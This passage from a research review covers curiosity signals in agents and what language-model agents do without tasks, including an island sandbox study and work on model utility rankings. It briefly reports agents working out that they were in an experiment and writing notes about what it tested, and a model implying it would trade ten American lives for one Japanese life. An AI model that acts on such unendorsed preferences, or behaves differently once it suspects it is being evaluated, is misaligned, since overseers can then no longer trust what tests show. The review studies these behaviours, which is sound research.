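The agent that sought prediction errors did about as well on the learnable half as if it had predicted 0.5 for every pixel. It had spent nearly all its time with the static. Schmidhuber's remedy did much better, but still worse than moving at random, probably because the change after a single update is a very noisy measure of progress. Visit counts ignore whether a square is learnable, but so do random moves, so this alone doesn't explain why counting did so badly.

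Random moves work unusually well here because the grid has no obstacles. They would work less well in a maze with locked doors. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their signal outside this small grid.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

To use competence as a signal, an agent needs to measure how well it does at each goal, usually by its success rate. Many designers favour goals with intermediate success rates, because an agent that preferred the goals it failed at most would work on impossible ones, and it would learn nothing from goals it always achieved.

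Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this idea to train a language model on problems that it sets for itself. The model first acts as a proposer and writes a task, for example a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the correct output. The model then acts as a solver and tries several times to work out the output without running the program. In other tasks it has to infer the input or the program itself. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate, the proposer's reward is

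$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training then improves the model in both roles. To write new tasks, the proposer is given a few of its old ones and instructed to make the new ones different.

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although they describe moderately difficult tasks as the best rewarded. With eight attempts at each task, the proposer's reward would be 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven.

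The formula also treats lucky guesses the same as skilled answers. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles a number through a very long calculation and returns the remainder after dividing the result by eight. A solver that can't follow the calculation will still guess the answer about one time in eight. The proposer could keep earning high rewards for this task without the solver learning anything, just as an agent that seeks surprise can keep earning rewards by watching static.

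The method worked despite this weakness. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained only on programming tasks they had invented, and their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The "zero" in the title refers to this stage of training. Both models had already learned from large amounts of text, which gave them plenty of material for inventing tasks.

### Learning progress

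Learning progress is the change in an agent's competence at a goal over recent practice. Unlike a success rate, it can distinguish a goal the agent is halfway to mastering from one it achieves half the time by luck. The table compares three signals for five imaginary goals. The intermediate-difficulty column uses the formula from *Absolute Zero*.

| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Failure rate | Intermediate difficulty | Change in success |
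|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Calling a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Being forgotten | 90% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

An agent that preferred a high failure rate would choose the impossible goal, and one that preferred intermediate difficulty would choose the coin toss. Only an agent that preferred learning progress would choose the goal at which it is improving. But learning progress also gives the lowest score to the goal the agent is forgetting, which probably needs practice. Many systems therefore use *absolute* learning progress, which ignores the minus sign and scores that goal at 0.3. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends the same change for models of human and animal curiosity.

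Using the absolute value of learning progress makes measurement error a bigger problem. If an agent predicts ten coin tosses and then another ten, its two success rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, purely by chance. These differences cancel out over time if their signs are kept, but their absolute values all count as progress. The coin toss therefore becomes attractive again unless the agent measures its competence over many attempts.

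Progress also can't be detected until the agent first succeeds. Someone who has almost learned to whistle has a success rate of zero, and so does someone who will never learn. An agent that followed learning progress alone would give up on whistling, so designers usually add some practice on randomly chosen goals.

According to *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, researchers first proposed learning progress as a practical method for machines that needs little computation, and only later proved that it is optimal under certain assumptions. They still haven't agreed on exactly how to calculate it.

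### Do people follow learning progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use this signal. Its 382 online participants learned what four families of cartoon monsters like to eat. On each trial, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it preferred and found out whether the guess was right.

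In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined their food. In the second, they also differed in a feature that didn't affect the food. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could do better than chance in the long run. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants could divide 250 more trials among the families as they liked. They were paid one dollar however well they did. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 received no such goal.

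People who expected a test spent 37% of their time on the random family, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. Those without a goal spent 23% on it and favoured the easiest family, at 33%. The instruction to learn helped overall, since 88 of the 196 people who received it mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who didn't. But it also led some people to work hard at something they could never learn. Their effort was reasonable, because they had no way of knowing that one of the families on the test was random.

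To find out what guided these choices, the researchers fitted a model to each person's data. It gives each family a utility

$$U = w_{PC} \times PC + w_{LP} \times LP$$

where $PC$ is the person's score over the last 15 trials with that family, and $LP$ is the difference between the earlier and later parts of those trials. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ show how strongly each quantity affected the person's choices. This model fitted better than one with only the score or only the progress for 71% of those who expected a test and 74% of those who did not.

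The result shows that progress influenced people's choices, but not that most people sought it. On a normalised scale, the average weight on progress was 0.06 for those who expected a test and 0.08 for the others, with standard deviations above 0.6. With such a wide spread around an average near zero, many of the weights must be negative, so some people apparently moved towards families in which their score was changing and others moved away.

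People who did seek progress learned more. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low scores. The two groups differed most on the random family, which those seeking low scores chose increasingly often after about 80 trials. However, the researchers grouped people by their choices rather than assigning strategies, so abler participants may simply have chosen differently.

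In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people move freely between environments that each produced a noisy but learnable sequence of events. Participants tended to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved on, expected progress and novelty both influenced which environment they chose next. People therefore seem to combine signals that engineers usually test one at a time.

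### Empowerment

An agent can also value situations for what they would allow it to do. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own future observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment* to find a measure that would suit any animal or machine. Homeostasis works in every species, but each species has had to evolve its own list of variables to regulate. The researchers noticed that many of the specific things organisms value also give them options. Sugar keeps a bacterium going long enough to reach other places, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello do better when they keep more moves available.

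The definition treats the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send to itself in this way:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading at the end. The maximum is over $p(a^n)$, the probabilities with which the agent might choose each sequence. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the reading reveals about the sequence:

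$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s|a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s|a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s|a')}$$

When each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose a robot on an open grid can see which square it is on and can either stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. One step has five possible results, so the robot's empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In two steps it can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor it can only stay or go back, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In a locked box the size of one square, it has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

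Noise does little to increase a robot's empowerment. A TV that shows static regardless of what the robot does adds nothing. A remote control with one button adds at most one bit per step, because the robot controls only whether the picture changes.

Empowerment depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never notices any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. But an animal that lives in the dark would gain empowerment from being able to produce a flash it can see, even if the flash had no other use.

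Empowerment also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to know the result of every sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 9,765,625 sequences. Empowerment also ranks places without ranking what to do in them. A robot that maximized it would go to a crossroads but have no reason to take one road over another, so empowerment may not work as an agent's only criterion.

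### The loop of an autotelic agent

A signal is only one part of an agent that sets its own goals. Colas and colleagues call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". In their framework, a goal consists of a compact description and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For a robot arm with a red cube and a drawer, one round of the loop might go like this:

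1. The robot observes that the cube is on the table and the drawer is shut.
2. It generates some candidate goals and selects one, such as "cube in drawer", using a signal like learning progress.
3. It attempts the goal. It opens the drawer but knocks the cube onto the floor.
4. It applies the achievement function for "cube in drawer" and gets 0.
5. It goes back over the attempt and treats it as a successful example of other goals, such as "drawer open" and "cube on floor". Researchers call this hindsight relabelling.
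6. It updates its behaviour, its estimate of its own competence and its rule for selecting goals, then starts again.

More advanced agents also learn the goal descriptions and achievement functions. But under the framework, an agent is autotelic as long as it makes the selection in step 2, even if a designer supplied everything else.

Whether an agent is called autotelic also depends on which components count as part of the agent and which as part of its training system. Agent57, a program for playing Atari games, has a component that decides at the start of each round how much weight to give curiosity. Its designers treated this component as a training technique outside the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if the component counts as part of the agent, the agent defines its own reward and is therefore autotelic.

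### Reducing the number of candidates

An agent can't estimate its progress on billions of goals, so the loop works only if step 2 starts from a manageable list. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* begins with a large set of "proto-goals", yes/no features of what the agent observes. In a text-based game, for example, every word that could appear on the screen might have its own proto-goal. The agent removes any proto-goal that it has never observed, can't reach or can't control.

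To test whether it can control a feature, the agent estimates how often it would encounter the feature under two policies, one that seeks it and one that avoids it. If the two estimates are about equal, the agent has no control over the feature. For example, an agent might encounter sunshine with probability 0.6 under either policy. The difference is 0, so sunshine is not a useful goal. For an open umbrella, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.05, so the agent keeps it as a goal. In small tests with ground-truth labels, the method correctly rejected a timer that ran by itself and pixels that lit up at random.

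The agent then gives each remaining goal $g$ a score:

$$u(g) = R(g) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(g)}}$$

$R(g)$ is the average outside reward the agent received when it achieved goal $g$, and $N(g)$ is the number of times it has achieved $g$. The agent draws candidate goals in proportion to this score. Among goals that have brought no reward, one achieved four times scores 0.5 and one achieved a hundred times scores 0.1, so the agent is five times as likely to draw the first. Once the agent succeeds at each of two goals more than 60% of the time, it combines them into a new one, such as being at the door while holding the key.

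In a taxi game with 34 proto-goals, the agent first learned to drive to different squares and then to move the passenger. It never adopted the passenger's destination as a goal, because it could not control the destination. In a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the agent learned within 200 million frames to push a word into place to create a new rule for winning. Agent57, which adds a reward for novelty, made no progress on this level in the same number of frames, though it eventually succeeded with careful tuning. The comparison slightly favours the proto-goal agent, because its designers had specified which features of the screen might matter.

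Pruning removes goals that are out of reach, but many of those left can still be pointless. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. An agent could make progress on one version after another indefinitely. Earlier attempts to define "interesting" with a formula had led to odd behaviour, so the researchers used a language model to judge which goals are interesting, on the theory that it has picked up a sense of what people find interesting from its training text.

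The system keeps an archive of tasks that simulated robots have learned or failed to learn. A language model uses a few similar tasks from the archive to propose a new one that should be both learnable and interesting. It then writes the code for a simulated world, a reward function and a test for success. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. Otherwise, a robot practises the task, starting from what an earlier robot learned on a related one.

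In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only 1. Most of the selection must therefore have happened when the model came up with the tasks, much as people's general tastes shaped which dinners they thought of before choosing one. The model also responded to failures. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the model left the box out of later platform tasks.

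The researchers also ran the system without any mention of interestingness, so that it aimed only for learnable tasks. The tasks it produced were significantly less varied. With the full system, the robots also learned a larger number of interesting tasks, but this is weaker evidence because a language model decided which tasks were interesting, using the same criterion as the system itself. The automatic tests for success agreed with human judges only 73% of the time.

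### Practising 25,000 goals

*MAGELLAN* instead addresses how to estimate learning progress when there are too many goals to test each one. Its toy world, Little-Zoo, has nearly 20 million goals. An agent can grasp things, or use water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. A goal is impossible if the scene lacks something necessary, such as water when the goal is to grow a lion.

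The experiments used a sample of 25,000 goals in about the same proportions as the full set, and 500,000 practice episodes. If the agent picked goals uniformly at random, each would get 20 episodes:

| Kind of goal | Share | Number of goals | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Grasp something | 16% | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 800 | 16,000 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 175 | 3,500 |
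| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 25 | 500 |

The agent would spend 800 times as many episodes on impossible goals as on carnivores, which are the hardest to grow.

The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters. A second copy of the model is the competence estimator. It takes the description of a goal $g$ as input, and a small network attached to it converts the model's internal representation into a probability of success, $C_{\theta_t}(g)$, where $\theta_t$ are the estimator's adjustable weights at time $t$. The estimator is trained to match its predictions to the results of the agent's recent episodes. Similar goals have similar representations, so a success at growing one plant also raises the estimate for growing others.

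The system saves old versions of the estimator, so it can compare the current estimate with one from $N$ updates earlier. The difference is the absolute learning progress:

$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \left|\,C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\,\right|$$

If the estimate for growing a carrot has gone from 0.3 to 0.5, its learning progress is 0.2. The agent picks a goal uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it picks each goal with a probability proportional to its learning progress, so a goal with 0.2 is twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.1. During training, $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.2. Four-fifths of the random picks are impossible goals, so even at the end of training, about 16% of episodes go to impossible goals.

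With so many goals, tiny errors in the estimates of learning progress can have large effects. Suppose that each of the 25 carnivore goals has a learning progress of 0.2 and that the true value for every other goal is zero. The carnivore goals then have a total weight of 5. If the estimator wrongly gives each of the 20,000 impossible goals a progress of 0.001, their total weight is 20, and four out of five episodes go to impossible goals.

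The experiments compared MAGELLAN with uniform sampling and with a method that tracks progress separately for each goal. Separate tracking has little data for estimating progress, since each goal gets only 20 episodes on average. Over eight runs of each method, MAGELLAN was the only one without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in every category.

A fourth method, which tracks progress for whole groups of goals that an expert defines in advance, learned faster. Here, each kind of possible goal had its own group, and all the impossible goals shared another. An agent that picks a group at random and then a goal within it spends 20% of its random episodes on carnivores instead of 0.1%, and 20% on impossible goals instead of 80%. The expert had in effect told the agent which goals were impossible, while MAGELLAN had to learn this.

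The estimator also worked reasonably well on goals it had never seen. Its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking, which assigns a success rate of zero to any new goal. The error was higher for carnivores, at 0.30.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent had been making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN's estimates carried over to similar goals in the new set, and the agent continued with those. When it had not been making progress on anything, the estimates did not help it choose, and the expert groups again led to faster discoveries. The researchers caution against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a small model in a tightly controlled setting. The agent also chose its goals from a fixed list rather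 than inventing them.

### What a designer still has to choose

Curiosity signals such as learning progress aren't tied to particular outcomes. A setpoint for water directs an agent towards water, but learning progress is calculated the same way whether the agent is learning to grow carrots or pick locks. Designers can therefore use such signals in worlds whose contents they don't know in advance.

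A designer still chose each of these signals, and the choices affect what an agent does. In the grid of screens, agents with the same prediction network either spent their time with static or avoided it, depending only on the signal they were given. The random network did well or badly depending on whether it received the agent's location or the picture on the screen. Even empowerment, which comes closest to being universal, requires someone to decide how many steps ahead to look and which sensors to include. A robot with a camera but no microphone would gain empowerment from a light switch but none from a doorbell. Harlow's monkeys presumably got their equivalent of these signals through evolution.

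## What language models do when given no task

Most language-model agents soon find something to do when researchers leave them without a task. Unlike agents that follow learning progress, they usually have no engineer-written formula for choosing goals. They also have no setpoints to maintain, and because their weights normally stay fixed while they work, they aren't learning from a reward.

### A ranking learned from text

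In pretraining, a company trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Much of this text is about people wanting things. To predict how "She had the afternoon free, so she" continues, the model has to learn that visiting a friend is a more likely ending than counting the floor tiles, and it can learn this from the text without any experience of free time.

When the same model controls an agent and writes "Next I will", these probabilities act as its criterion for selecting a goal. Suppose the model gives "build a tower" a probability of 0.3 and "spell my name" a probability of 0.03. The agent will set out to build a tower ten times as often as it sets out to spell its name. It can come up with a goal and select it in one step, without listing and comparing candidates. Many current models write out their reasons before they act, but they generate those reasons from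 the same kind of probabilities.

In post-training, the company adjusts the model, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. A common method also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Under both pressures, the ideal result is to choose a goal $g$ with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(g) \propto p_{\text{old}}(g)\,e^{\,r(g)/\beta}$$

where $r(g)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 1 and spelling a name earns 2 points more than building a tower, its relative probability rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The agent now builds a tower only 1.35 times as often. Post-training can therefore change the ranking a great deal, but a goal that was extremely unlikely after pretraining tends to stay rare.

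The prompt shifts the probabilities again without changing the model. If the instructions describe the agent as curious, the model tends to write what a curious character would do next. An observer who sees only the final choice can't tell how much pretraining, post-training and the prompt each contributed.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues left thirteen agents on a simulated island. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 inside the company's coding assistant. They perceived the island as a text list of objects with positions, sizes and colours, and acted through six commands, such as jump, pick up and throw. Each session began with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it automatically received a message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software reset the island and started a new session, so the agent kept only the files it had written.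 One file was for events and another for knowledge and techniques.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out patterns, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, the highest point, which is too tall to jump onto from the platform below. The first got there in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. One agent used the ring as a basketball hoop and later set up cubes as bowling pins. Another built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Some agents rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop.

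One agent recorded fifty cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds in total. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent must have been grabbing most of the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and started over under stricter rules. The researchers hadn't given it a standard for juggling, so it presumably took one from human text, where juggling means letting the ball fly.

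Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that improved their later performance. This is convincing for the agents' techniques, but their goals were mostly familiar human ones. The agents made constellations, a sundial and a Christmas tree, which an agent that had never read about people would be unlikely to choose.

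### How identical agents diverged

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so even identical agents soon do different things. Small differences in the first hour went into the notes, and each later session started from those notes.

The agent that laid out the butterfly and the sailboat was strongly influenced by its own notes. At the start of each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, it reviewed its list of the figures it had already made, then drew one that was missing. The notes thus gave it a novelty criterion, but only for drawings. The same agent had also recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts it by about two centimetres and is useless for climbing, and had advised its future self not to waste time on it. Jumping does work if the agent moves at the same time, and the other twelve agents all recorded this technique. The incorrect note therefore probably ruled out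 every goal on the raised platforms for thirty hours.

Behavior also varied by model. Cloos and colleagues gave the same instructions to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups took up far fewer activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. However, each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the software may explain part of the difference.

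The researchers also compared Opus 4.7 with two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, over ten hours. A language model scored each model on four signs of play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent changes or drops freely. Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on each sign. The scores add up over episodes, so an agent could score higher just by doing more. The judge, also a Claude model, may have favoured play in a style like its own.

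### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each of the thirteen Opus 4.7 agents four tasks, with one hour and a fresh island for each task. Thirteen new agents with empty notes did the same tasks.

| Result | Thirty hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Most towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
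| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Both groups used the same model weights, so the difference between them had to come from the files.

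Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the notes of three agents and running each version five times on every task. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Another agent had noted that throwing a block while jumping sends it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire.

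Notes could also make agents perform worse. One agent believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks into place, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that belief. Two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, which was shorter than any new agent's tower.

The agents therefore gained useful skills by pursuing goals that nobody had assigned or rewarded. The deletions show less about how the agents chose those goals, because the researchers assigned the goals in these tests. A more direct test would be to take the agent that drew, delete its note about jumping, leave it alone for another thirty hours and see whether it started climbing.

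### The file that described the agents as curious

In the main runs, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives in every session) called the agent a being living in its world. It also instructed the agent to embody the persona in the file that described it as curious. In one caption, Cloos and colleagues say that they asked the agent to be curious and to explore. If an agent with these instructions builds a tower, it might only be following them.

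To check this, the researchers ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the persona file. They also cut their additions to the system prompt to little more than the location of the workspace and the address of the island's interface. These agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the original thirteen. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the persona file but did much less. Describing the agent as curious therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for this variety.

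The five runs don't show that the model would have acted without encouragement, because the other settings stayed the same. The agent still received an automatic message asking it to keep going, and if it answered with a full stop, it would get the same message again. The memory file templates still had prompts for techniques and for hypotheses, along with what would confirm or refute them, which could easily encourage an agent to experiment. The list of commands also suggested things to try, such as "Throw".

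The comparison was also fairly crude, because it counted activities from a fixed list in only five runs. It could have missed a persona that made agents play more often or give up less easily. Opus 4.7 had also been through post-training, in which Anthropic shapes its models' character. If the curiosity came from post-training, deleting the persona file wouldn't remove it. Testing this would require a comparison with a model that has only been pretrained, and such a model might not be able to operate the island.

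### Agents with only text around them

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents much less to work with. They had a store for notes and could send messages to a human operator, but they had no world to act in. The prompt said that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Six models each had three runs of ten cycles, and in every cycle the agent received its own last response as a note to itself. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

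| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 designed a search method based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs in the program, which it had no way to run. One Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. The Opus agents all turned to questions about their own nature.

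Three runs per model is a small sample, and Szeider used settings that make a model stick closely to its most likely words, so some consistency is unsurprising. The settings can't fully explain it, because Grok 4 had the strictest one and still produced all three patterns. The prompt's references to cycles, memories and an operator probably contributed to the introspection, since they left the agent little to investigate except its own situation. Similarly, in early runs on the island, when agents could still see the surrounding folders, some worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

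Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and told it to propose its own tasks and to be curious. The agent could read and write files and run code. Over many runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for prime or square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues point out that they are common in training data. This is therefore the clearest case of an agent choosing the tasks that its training text had made most likely.

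The agent looked at the files around it only when instructed to be curious, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It also repeated tasks it had forgotten to record. Its tasks were most varied when it stored each one with its actions and their outcome. Like the agent that drew a new figure every hour, it needed a record of the past to avoid repeating itself. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run but then lost the advice because it hadn't written it down.

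All three studies fit the idea that models take their goals from human text, which Szeider considers the most plausible explanation. They also suggest that the text allows many different choices. Post-training, model size and environment all varied between the studies, so they can't show which of these led one agent to write a calculator and another to build a monument.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

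Researchers can ask a model what it prefers instead of watching what it does. If the model has a general selection criterion, its answers should be consistent with a single ranking.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. Each question described two outcomes and asked the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$:

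$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. If a horse has an average utility of 2 and a kayak has an average utility of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should choose the horse 84% of the time.

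The larger the model, the better one set of utilities predicted its answers. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a horse to a kayak, a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

The rankings were also structured somewhat like final and instrumental goals. Larger models tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the consequences unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

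The models had some preferences that no company would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. More capable models also had utilities more similar to each other's, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. But these were chat models, which companies also post-train for similar purposes, and that could have contributed to the similarity.

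### Changing the wording and the options

A ranking that changed with the wording of the question would be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Mazeika and colleagues reworded their questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings hardly changed, but the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

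Studies of moral and cultural values have found less stability. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking about the same moral preference in several phrasings reveals contradictions that a single phrasing hides. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in models come from the models or from the survey design, and concluded that such surveys have significant limitations. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues also found that the method of asking strongly affects how consistent a model's values look. These studies used different questions, so they don't refute the ranking of 500 outcomes, but they suggest that results from two models are weak evidence that it is robust.

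In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For an endangered species, for example, the versions could range from a slight delay in its decline to a full recovery. They then had models compare each version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers a modest recovery to some other outcome, it should also prefer a full recovery to that outcome. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversals.

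This sounds worse than it is, because a single reversal in six steps is enough to fail. If reversals were independent, a rate of about 8% per step would produce the same average. The test also has a loophole, since a model passes if its choices don't respond to the improvements at all. The table shows some of the results without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Sequences with no reversal | Sequences with a clear upward trend |
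|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 after post-training | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 after pretraining only | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Opus 4.6 did well on the first measure partly because its choices often stayed the same even as the option improved. The results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with size, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

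The two GLM-4.5 rows offer a rare look at pretraining by itself. After pretraining alone, the model already tended to favour better versions of an outcome, so it had learned a rough sense of better and worse from text. Post-training seems to have made its choices much more orderly, though part of that gap may come from the scoring. The pretrained model's preferences came directly from its word probabilities, where tiny dips can count as reversals, while the other models had to choose an answer.

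Models are also inconsistent when they put numbers on preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a given person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, the mug plus $10 should be a fair trade for the lamp, but the models' answers didn't fit any single set of values. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they show only that a model can be bad at keeping such numbers consistent, no matter whose preferences they are.

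### Preferring an outcome and working for it

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the ranking method on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, so the earlier finding of orderly rankings held up.

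The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, the work for the preferred outcome was judged better 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

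The models were capable of doing better. When the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against work done without that instruction. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2%. Consequences could matter too, since work that would benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that companies probably train models to avoid, so a trained aversion may affect effort even though a ranking of countries or animals does not.

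Zhou and Ackerman conclude that orderly preferences aren't evidence of motivation in other settings. This seems right for effort, but a preference can guide a choice without affecting effort. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will order tea, but probably wouldn't write a better essay to win a cup. The open questions about paintings tested choice, and the rankings partly predicted the answers. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

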